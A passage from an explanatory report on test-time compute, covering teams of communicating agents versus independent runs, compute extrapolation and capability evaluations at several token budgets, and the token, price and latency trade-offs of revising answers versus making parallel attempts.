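Material from other problems therefore raised the score of a single attempt by at most about 3 points. Repeated attempts at the same problem helped more, but the comparison is unequal because their figures are the best scores over 20 rounds. On the 2025 AIME, they also used nearly ten times as many tokens as one of the methods that drew on other problems.

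*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses longer and more realistic series. It contains 120 series of five professional assignments, and an agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. Across 17 combinations of models and agent software, feedback and one resubmission raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 points. Agents resubmitted the same assignment, so the gain isn't evidence that feedback carried over to later ones. No agent got to resubmit without feedback, so the effect of feedback also can't be separated from the effect of a second attempt.

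The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would get similar results, passing about 47% of the assignments and completing about 25% of the series. This similarity doesn't show that the system failed to learn, because a constant pass rate could be a sign of learning if later assignments are harder.

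The benchmark allows a cleaner test, because an agent can start partway through a series with the necessary files. Comparing that agent with one that had completed the earlier assignments would show how much the experience itself helped.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. But it measures progress within a single long task, where feedback on early work can apply directly to what the agent does next.

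## Agents working for hours: shared findings against independent runs

An agent that works for hours with tools gets feedback from them throughout, so each attempt is already sequential. A developer who runs several agents at once still has to decide whether they see one another's findings. If they do, a discovery or a dead end in one run can change what the others try next, whereas otherwise the runs are just very long independent attempts.

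### A shared directory

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents that share findings with agents that run independently. Each team consists of identical agents with the same instructions, no assigned roles and no leader. Each agent has its own context and scratch folder, but the team shares a message log, a list of scores, and notes on approaches that worked or failed. At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot and declares an approach different from those already taken. Agents are instructed to adopt a teammate's approach only when it has clearly scored better, and to keep some variation of their own.

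The study compares team@k, the result of k communicating agents, with best@k, the best result among k agents that run separately. Every agent has the same model and resources in both cases. Only the teams can follow the instruction to take different approaches, so the comparison measures the combined effect of that instruction and of sharing findings.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. Each game has 6 to 10 levels. Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games and limited the number of actions per level. They chose a model that fails most of the games because newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, now solve them easily. A game counted as solved if any agent cleared every level.

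| Number of agents | Separate | Communicating | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The teams therefore did as well as 4.3 and 6.6 times as many independent agents. The paper summarises this as a team of k agents matching 4k independent agents, with an advantage that grows with k. All the games that teams of five solved came from four of the 25.

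| Game | Single runs that solved it | Best of five separate agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 of 64 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 of 64 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 of 64 | 7.8% | 15% |

The team's advantage is real, since chance can't explain 64 failures by separate agents on LP85 against the team's 65% success rate, but its size is much less certain. A pool of 33 separate agents matches the team's average by nearly always solving FT09 and solving AR25 and SB26 about half of the time each, though it never solves LP85. The estimates for AR25 and SB26 each depend on a single successful run. If there had been two successes in each game, about 21 separate agents would have matched the team, while if there had been none in one of the two games, it would have taken all 64. The factor of four is therefore a rough figure for one model on a few games.

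Counting progress on unsolved games, teams of five got further on average than the best of five separate agents in 18 of the 25 games. They got less far in the other seven, where the largest gap was under one level.

A single agent given more time did not match the team. With five times the usual number of actions, it never finished SB26 and cleared each level of LP85 in at most 10% of its runs. But when five communicating agents shared one agent's action budget, they did worse on both games than one agent using the whole budget. Across all the games, separate agents also did better than communicating ones until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Park and colleagues call this early loss a coordination tax.

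### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In the other two tasks, agents can check their numerical score as often as they like. In the first, agents write a program that packs polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the average share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. In the second, they build the smallest file that can recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with at least 99.4% accuracy.

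| Task, model and time limit | Best separate run | Best team | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Packing, Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) | 0.894 |
| Compression, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes (4 runs) | 1,957 bytes (team of four) | 2,461 bytes |

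The three-hour comparison is the fairest of the packing results, because 60 single runs and 20 teams of three both use up to 180 hours of agent time. It compares only the best run on each side, so it doesn't show how a typical team performs. Results must vary widely, since the best three-hour team beat Sonnet teams that had four members and far more time.

Three agents produced the record packing program. The first noticed that placing pieces as low as possible left enclosed gaps, and proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most occupied squares. Its version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. The second agent rebuilt the method from the message in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. The third also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best single agent tried the contact rule too, but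 did not get as far with it in three hours.

In the compression task, sharing let one agent combine its design with a teammate's, which agents in separate runs couldn't have done. The agent had a 1,993-byte classifier when the team's best was already down to 1,970. It combined its own network with the final layer of the teammate's and got 1,959 bytes, which the teammate then reduced to 1,957 by reordering some of the numbers.

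### Passing on each discovery

Park and colleagues explain these gains with a simple model. Suppose a task requires three discoveries in a fixed order, and two agents would need the following numbers of hours for them:

| | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Sharing each discovery | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Working separately, the faster agent finishes after 9 hours. If both agents continue from each discovery as soon as either makes it, they finish after 6 hours. The team's time is the sum of the shortest times for each discovery, which can never be larger than the faster agent's total.

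The advantage of sharing findings grows with the number of discoveries a task requires. Suppose each discovery takes an agent one hour on average, with the same chance of success in every minute. If a task requires ten discoveries within five hours, the chance that at least one of five separate agents finishes is about 15%, compared with more than 99.9% for a team of five that shares its findings. Sharing can also cause anchoring, in which the agents all follow the same lead. If anchoring makes the five agents search only as effectively as two independent ones, the team's chance falls to 54%.

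The model assumes that agents can recognise a discovery and share it without overhead. Sharing findings and running independently are equally fast when a task requires only one discovery, so sharing brings no benefit if agents can't recognise progress before the end.

That may be why communication did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through a command line. Sonnet 4.6 solved 52.5% of them with one agent, 60.7% with two communicating agents, and 62.4% with two agents working separately. The official tests run only after the agents have finished, and the checks available earlier can be incomplete. In one task, agents must find a matrix's largest eigenvalue, but the public check tests only whether the answer is an eigenvalue.

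The gap between 60.7% and 62.4% is only one or two tasks. The comparison also favoured the separate agents, because they produced two results and the official tests needed to accept only one, while the team produced a single result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that communication does harm, but it shows none of the large gains seen in the games.

Other evidence on sharing is mixed. Park and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which coordinating agents found more software vulnerabilities than separate ones but used more tokens and searched more widely. Where both groups searched the same area, they used a similar number of tokens per vulnerability. *ExComm* (2026) has parallel agents exchange corrections only after a tool has checked them, and redirects agents whose work has become too similar. With two small models, it beat the best competing methods by an average of 5.0%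 and 5.7%.

### Dividing the work

In these experiments, every agent pursues the whole goal. A team can also divide a job into parts, usually to finish sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to run in order, s agents can speed it up by at most

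1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Five agents can therefore be at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times as fast if 50% can, and 1.2 times as fast if 20% can.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts each. In the most parallel version, 18 parts were independent. In the mixed version, 10 parts formed a chain and the other 10 were independent. In the most serial version, 16 parts depended on one another. The researchers either assigned the parts in advance or let the agents choose them. Each team ran on a single model, which was Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

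Teams with assigned parts were fastest on the parallel jobs and gained almost nothing on the serial ones, broadly as the law predicts. Their median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent. Teams that chose their own parts were typically slower than a single agent, with a median of 0.88 times its speed. They edited the same file at the same time, overwrote finished work, and started parts before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. These teams also sent more messages, and the number grew with team size.

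Letting agents choose did have one advantage, because a fast agent could take over work from a slow one. The median wait for the slowest agent was 1.4 seconds per round when agents chose and 2.6 seconds with fixed assignments. On serial jobs, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. The figures for fixed assignments also leave out the work of dividing the job, which the researchers had already done.

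Park's teams also organised themselves but gained far more. They had private folders and locks on shared files, which prevent much of the overwriting. More importantly, no agent was waiting for another's part, so one that got stuck did not hold up the others. In a divided job, an agent's mistake or delay can stop those that depend on it.

### Improvement beyond the training budget

Long runs also raise the question of whether a model can use much more computing power on a task than it did in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens. Some models benefit from longer chains only up to that length, while others keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement compute extrapolation.

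Tillman sets the boundary at a level N such that tasks using more than N account for at most 1% of all training compute, so that one unusually long training task doesn't change the classification. Two numbers describe the extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. If a model scores 60% at N and the trend predicts 70% at 10N, a measured score of 65% gives a slope of 0.5.

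Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 did not extrapolate in this way, and that developers began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. *E3* found that most existing reasoning models improved little beyond their training budgets. One way to change this was to train them to try, check and refine several ideas before answering.

The distinction matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack. If a model stops improving at 100,000 tokens, a test with that limit shows roughly the best it can do with this method. But if it would keep improving, someone who used a thousand times more tokens might succeed where the test failed. Testers outside the company usually can't tell whether a model would keep improving, because they don't know how much compute each training task used.

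Each model may still have a maximum useful token budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this maximum as having grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A test with a budget above the maximum could then be conclusive, but the budget would have to rise with each generation of models.

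### What evaluators now report

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cybersecurity tests to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increases the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. On one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops.

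Performance may rise with a larger budget because the model can search longer and correct more mistakes, or simply because it can finish tasks that take more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates these two causes. AISI's data partly support the second, because the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

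Success depends on the number of attempts and on feedback, as well as on tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing up to 999 answers per run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, repeated submission raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. On three of the five benchmarks, this feedback made no significant difference. The main analysis gave credit for any right answer in a run, even if the model later replaced it, so the gains without feedback are larger than a user would see.

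McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten separate runs that used the same total number of tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten began to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
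| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the three benchmarks where agents use tools, splitting the token budget across several runs helped only when each run had enough tokens to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the three newest models did worse with ten runs than with one, though the test had only 12 problems.

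McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets, state the rules on attempts and feedback, and compare generations of models under the same conditions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, likewise finds a score at one level of spending unsatisfactory if returns don't level off, and suggests reporting how much each increase in spending adds. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed extending this to the frameworks that companies use to prepare for dangerous capabilities. AISI now tests at several budgets and reports both the hardest tasks models solve and how reliably they solve them. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget, beyond which a model doesn't solve any harder tasks.

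Even a full curve for separate runs can fail to show what communicating agents could do. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound, partly because they left out methods that mix long and parallel runs. A tester who ran Sonnet 4.6 separately 64 times on LP85 would have recorded no successes, although five communicating agents usually solved it.

Few testers can cover all these conditions. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some have only days before a model's release, and many share a connection with usage limits that rule out large tests. AISI is therefore developing ways to predict performance at high budgets from runs with lower budgets.

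## What sequential solving costs in tokens, money and time

Revision needs longer prompts than fresh attempts and takes more time, and a developer can estimate both costs in advance.

### Tokens and prices

Suppose the original prompt has q tokens, each attempt has a tokens, and the model makes K attempts. With fresh attempts, the model reads the prompt K times, or Kq tokens in total. With revisions that include the full history, attempt number k reads the prompt and k − 1 earlier attempts. Over all K attempts, the model reads

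Kq + aK(K − 1)/2

With q = 500, a = 2,000 and K = 8, the model reads 60,000 tokens when revising, compared with 4,000 when making fresh attempts. It writes 16,000 tokens in both cases. With 16 revisions, it would read 248,000 tokens, because the formula contains K². If each failure also adds f tokens of feedback, a + f replaces a in the formula.

The difference in price is much smaller than the difference in tokens read. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the companies' main text models all cost five times as much per token written as per token read. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, which gives these totals for the eight attempts:

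| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 4,000 | 16,000 | $0.34 |
| Revision, full history | 60,000 | 16,000 | $0.56 |
| Revision, full history, cached | 60,000 | 16,000 | $0.40 |
| Revision, last attempt only | 18,000 | 16,000 | $0.39 |

Reading 15 times as many tokens therefore adds about two thirds to the bill. This proportion grows with the number of attempts, and at 11 attempts, reading the earlier ones costs as much as writing all 11. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, every amount in the table is half as large.

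With caching, the company stores a prompt it has already processed, and the next prompt costs less if it begins with the same text. Storing text with Opus 5.5 costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million. In the example, 14,500 tokens are stored and the other 45,500 are read from the cache, so sending the full history costs almost as little as sending only the last attempt, and a developer can choose whichever works better. At this price the cache lasts only five minutes, so feedback from a slow test or a busy person may arrive after it has expired. OpenAI will keep a prompt for 12 hours at twice the price of keeping it for 30 minutes.

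Other pricing rules also favour fresh attempts. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that can wait for batch processing, which would cut the price of eight fresh attempts to $0.17. Revisions could get the same discount, but each would have to wait for the previous batch to finish. Long histories can also raise the price. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, and with attempts of 20,000 tokens, the sixth prompt in a chain would exceed that threshold.

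Both methods cost less if attempts are made one at a time and a verifier can end the run at the first success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, a run of up to eight attempts takes 3.1 on average. Revision with the full history and without caching then costs about $0.18, and sequential fresh attempts cost $0.13. Sending all eight fresh attempts at once still costs $0.34, because the developer pays for all of them even if the first succeeds.

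The history adds less to the cost for reasoning models if the prompt leaves out their earlier thinking. If each attempt consists of 8,000 tokens of thinking and a 2,000-token solution, and the prompt for each revision includes only the earlier solutions, eight revisions cost $1.84 and eight fresh attempts cost $1.62. Gu and colleagues found that models tend to think less when they revise. If the thinking fell to 2,000 tokens after the first attempt, the eight revisions would cost $1.00.

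### Waiting time

At 50 tokens per second, a 2,000-token attempt takes 40 seconds, and eight revisions, done one after another, take 320 seconds. Eight fresh attempts sent together take as long as the slowest one, so if the longest is 3,000 tokens, they finish in 60 seconds. Paying for faster generation can narrow the gap. Anthropic's fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, so the uncached revisions would take at least 128 seconds and cost $1.12.

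Parallel attempts can be nearly as fast as a single attempt, even on one machine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. They scaled sequentially by using budget forcing to lengthen a single chain of thought from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and in parallel by taking a majority vote over separate chains. Neither method involved feedback.

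On the MATH-500 problems, the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1-32B reached about 83% accuracy both by writing one long chain and by voting across parallel chains. The long chain used one-ninth as many tokens, but voting was 1.6 times faster. This is because the processor has to load all 64 gigabytes of the model's parameters from memory to generate a token, and loading takes longer than the calculation. The processor can use the same load to compute the next token of 16 chains in almost the same time as for one. An extra chain of 1,024 tokens adds only a quarter of a gigabyte to load.

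| Chain length | One chain | Vote over parallel chains | Vote with speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 75.0%, 96 s | 79.4%, 97 s | 82.3%, 57 s |
| 2,048 | 83.4%, 158 s | 86.2%, 159 s | 85.9%, 96 s |
| 4,096 | 84.9%, 281 s | 88.3%, 285 s | 91.7%, 179 s |
| 8,192 | 85.4%, 420 s | 89.6%, 428 s | 92.7%, 283 s |

Doubling the single chain from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens added 8.4 points and 62 seconds, while voting added 4.4 points and half a second. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which speeds up each chain without lowering its accuracy. Speculative decoding and extra chains use the same idle capacity, so too much of both slows the model down.

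The extra chains add almost no time only while the processor has spare capacity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that a large server handling hundreds or thousands of requests at once is limited by how fast it can calculate, so token count is a reasonable measure of cost there. A customer who sends eight requests to such a server may still get the answers quickly, but someone has to pay for the computing capacity they use.

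Parallel solving loses its speed advantage when there are more attempts than the hardware can run together. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) ran a small mathematics model with room for four solutions at a time, so voting over more than four answers took several rounds. Their method has the model revise each solution until a revision repeats it exactly, then starts a fresh attempt. The model checks unchanged text in blocks of 32 tokens, so repeating a 512-token solution takes 17 steps instead of 513. On a single GPU, with equal computation, this method took a median of 78.5 seconds per problem and voting took 176.5, with equal accuracy. With waiting time held equal instead, accuracy was again equal, but voting used less than half as much computation as the revision method.

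Ordinary revision has no such shortcut. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), a study of revising documents and other work produced in conversation, reports that with revision, waiting time rose roughly in proportion to the number of calls, while parallel samples took less than 1.5 times as long as a single pass.

In *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured longer runs on problems from the 2024 HMMT competition. Every method in the table except voting started with 32 attempts per problem and then ran three more rounds of 32. Self-Refine revised each attempt separately. PaCoRe gave the model the answers from the previous round for every new attempt. RSE, their own method, had the model extract useful conclusions and dead ends from each attempt, and added these notes to later prompts.

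| Method | Waiting time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 128 fresh attempts | 366 s | 68.9% |
| PaCoRe | 733 s | 73.1% |
| RSE | 1,201 s | 74.4% |
| Self-Refine | 1,382 s | 65.6% |

Self-Refine took almost four times as long as voting and was less accurate. The other two methods were 4 to 6 points more accurate than voting but took two to three times as long, which may be acceptable for a research problem but not for a chat.

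### What the feedback costs

Running tests is usually the cheapest source of feedback. OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes in a container with one gigabyte of memory, and bills eligible sessions by the minute with a five-minute minimum. A five-minute session can test several programs and costs less than a cent, while one of the 2,000-token attempts on GPT-6.1 Sol costs about two cents. Large projects cost more to test. Five minutes with 16 gigabytes of memory costs $0.12, nearly as much as six attempts.

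A critique can easily cost as much as a fresh attempt. If Opus 5.5 reads the problem and a 2,000-token solution, then writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and comments, the critique costs $0.05, compared with $0.042 for a fresh attempt. In RSE, extracting the notes used about 39% of all computation, and extracting them and removing duplicates took about 28% of the time. A stronger model judged 81% of the notes correct, and checking them for errors would add to the cost. When Wang, Shi and colleagues filled the prompt with correct notes only, accuracy after one round rose from 71.9% to 73.8%. With 60% of the notes wrong, it fell to 59.5%, close to the 57.4% the model scored without any notes.

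Choosing among finished attempts also costs money if a model does it. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five low-cost reasoning models and counted the cost of every call, including critiques and selection. On 100 programming problems, each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best. The judges chose correctly in 376 of 500 cases. Picking the program that passed the most examples supplied with the problem was right in 453, and leaving out the judge saved 12% to 49% of the cost. The judges did worse mostly because they failed to return a usable choice, and using the first program in those cases raised their total to 437. In mathematics, judges with the same fallback got 186 answers right, against 182 for a majority vote, which cost 12% to 21% less.

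A comparison of model costs alone leaves out human feedback, which may be the largest expense. At $60 an hour, five minutes of a person's time costs $5, as much as about 120 fresh attempts in the Opus example. A rubric that takes two hours to write costs $120, or $0.12 per answer if it is used for 1,000 answers. Human feedback can still be worthwhile, since people often have to read the answer anyway, and telling the model what is wrong then takes little extra time.

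### A break-even rule

After a failed attempt, a revision is the better buy if it adds more to the chance of success per dollar than a fresh attempt does. With a verifier that recognises success, the condition is

(chance that the revision succeeds) / (its cost, including feedback) > (chance that a fresh attempt succeeds) / (its cost)

If the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, the average cost of reaching a solution is the cost of an attempt divided by that chance, so following the rule gives the cheaper route. The next table applies the rule to the Opus example, with invented success rates. The test result adds 100 tokens to the revision prompt, but running the test adds no extra cost because fresh attempts need testing too.

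| Next attempt | Cost | Chance of success | Average cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 4.2 cents | 15% | 28 cents |
| Revision after a test result | 5.0 cents | 35% | 14 cents |
| Revision after a critique | 10.0 cents | 20% | 50 cents |

The revision based on a test result is clearly worth its price, because it only needs a success rate above 18%. The revision based on a critique is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, but it is worse value because it would need a success rate of 36% to break even.

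The success rate used for a fresh attempt has to be the rate after a failure, which is lower than the rate on all problems. In the earlier example of a model that never solves half of the problems, first attempts succeed 30% of the time, but a fresh attempt after one failure succeeds only 17% of the time. A developer who uses the 30% figure will revise too rarely.

The better choice can change when time matters more than money. In the example, one revision after a test result takes 40 seconds, costs 5 cents and has a 35% chance of success. Running eight fresh attempts at once would take perhaps 60 seconds, cost 34 cents and have a 73% chance of success if their results were independent.

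Without a verifier, the cost of each revision should be weighed against the net change in accuracy. With the best prompt that Wu and colleagues tested, accuracy rose by only about one point per revision. Revising is not worthwhile if it breaks more answers than it fixes, however little it costs.

Yang and colleagues report real prices for this kind of comparison. On 60 hard mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash either critiqued its answer and revised it if it found a fault, or wrote three answers and chose one by judging or voting. The last column gives the extra money spent on all 60 problems divided by the number of extra problems solved, both compared with one attempt by Flash.

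| Method | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost per extra problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, one attempt | 46 | $0.051 | |
| Flash, self-critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 | $1.35 |
| Flash, three attempts and a vote | 50 | $0.144 | $1.40 |
| Flash, three attempts and a judge | 52 | $0.176 | $1.25 |
| Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 | $0.28 |

The three ways of spending more on Flash were about equally good value, and the differences mean little because each was run only once. On one of the two extra problems solved through revision, the first attempt had produced no answer. The stronger model, Opus, was far better value than any of the three. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, but even then each extra problem solved would cost more than $0.60 with Flash, compared with $0.42 with Opus. The rule should therefore include a third option, a single attempt by a better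 model.

### Several chains, each revised

A developer doesn't have to choose between eight revisions and eight fresh attempts. Two chains of four attempts each, or four chains of two, use the same number of attempts. With the earlier prices and 40 seconds per attempt, the costs are as follows:

| Chains × attempts in each | Tokens read | Cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 4,000 | $0.34 | 40 s |
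| 4 × 2 | 12,000 | $0.37 | 80 s |
| 2 × 4 | 28,000 | $0.43 | 160 s |
| 1 × 8 | 60,000 | $0.56 | 320 s |

Researchers call the number of chains the width and the number of attempts in each chain the depth. One or two revisions take few tokens and little money or time, so the question is how much the results improve with greater depth.

Many rounds of revision can keep helping when a model is trained to repair its work and has a reliable checker. *OProver* (2026) describes models that write proofs in Lean and revise them using the proof checker's messages. For a fixed total number of attempts, chains of 16 rounds, the longest tested, worked best on four of five benchmarks once the total was large enough. On the hardest benchmark, a set of Putnam competition problems, chains of 8 rounds worked best. With 256 attempts, the larger model proved 11.3% of these problems using 32 chains of 8 rounds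 and 10.7% using 16 chains of 16, a difference of about four problems. These comparisons count only attempts, so they leave out the extra tokens in the longer prompts that long chains need.

*OProver*'s explanation is that width matters most when each chain rarely succeeds. If each chain has a 2% chance, at least one of 32 chains succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 28% for 16 chains, so doubling the depth has to roughly double the chance per chain to make up for halving the width. At a 30% chance per chain, at least one chain almost always succeeds with either 32 or 16, so halving the width makes almost no difference.

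*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) concludes from ten engineering tasks that depth matters more than width. A program scored each design, and GPT-OSS-120B had 256 evaluations to improve it. The researchers set the best score on each task to 1.

| Chains × evaluations in each | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 × 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 × 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 × 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 × 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.91 |

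The same figures are a good argument for using four chains. Four chains score only 1% lower than one, and they finish in a quarter of the time if they run side by side and every evaluation takes equally long. In longer runs on the full set of 47 tasks, most improvements came in the first 30 or so steps and later ones were smaller, so a chain of 64 steps had already made most of its progress, while a chain of 16 had not.

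Studies that count waiting time also support some depth first and then more width. For the coding agent in *SWE-Lego* (2026), letting one run continue was the best use of a short wait, but progress levelled off after 100 to 140 turns, and beyond that it was better to do several runs and choose among them with a verifier. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026), the best settings were usually between a very narrow search and a single wide round, with moderate to large widths doing better when waiting time was counted. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a search that starts with many branches and concentrates on the promising ones as the budget runs out.

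*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) varied width and depth within a fixed budget on three mathematical problems and found no setting that was best for all models and tasks. More depth helped mainly when the chosen line of work was already promising. The method of Bilal and colleagues doesn't fix the depth in advance, but ends a chain when revision stops changing it. About half of first revisions changed nothing. Still, because revisions took time, the method had only about a sixth as many votes as plain voting. With equal computation, it matched plain voting on three of five sets of mathematics problems and trailed by up to 7.3 points on the other two.

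When chains share their results, the number of tokens read can grow with the square of the number of chains. In PaCoRe, each of the 32 new attempts reads 32 earlier answers of about 1,000 tokens, for a total of about a million tokens per round. RSE reads about as much in its first round of revision, mainly to extract the notes, but its attempts involve much longer reasoning. It generated about 525,000 tokens in that round, compared with 99,000 for PaCoRe, and was 1.3 points more accurate.

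A cheaper way to mix parallel and sequential solving adds just one sequential step. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read five parallel answers and write a final one. With answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 3-billion-parameter reader model averaged 56.1% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 49.7% for a majority vote and 53.0% for the best reward model. At least one of the five answers was right 59.7% of the time. With answers from a Llama model, the reader scored 42.0%, above the vote at 39.5% but below the reward model at 43.4%. The reader must be trained first, but then adds only one call to a small model, whatever the size of the model that wrote the answers.
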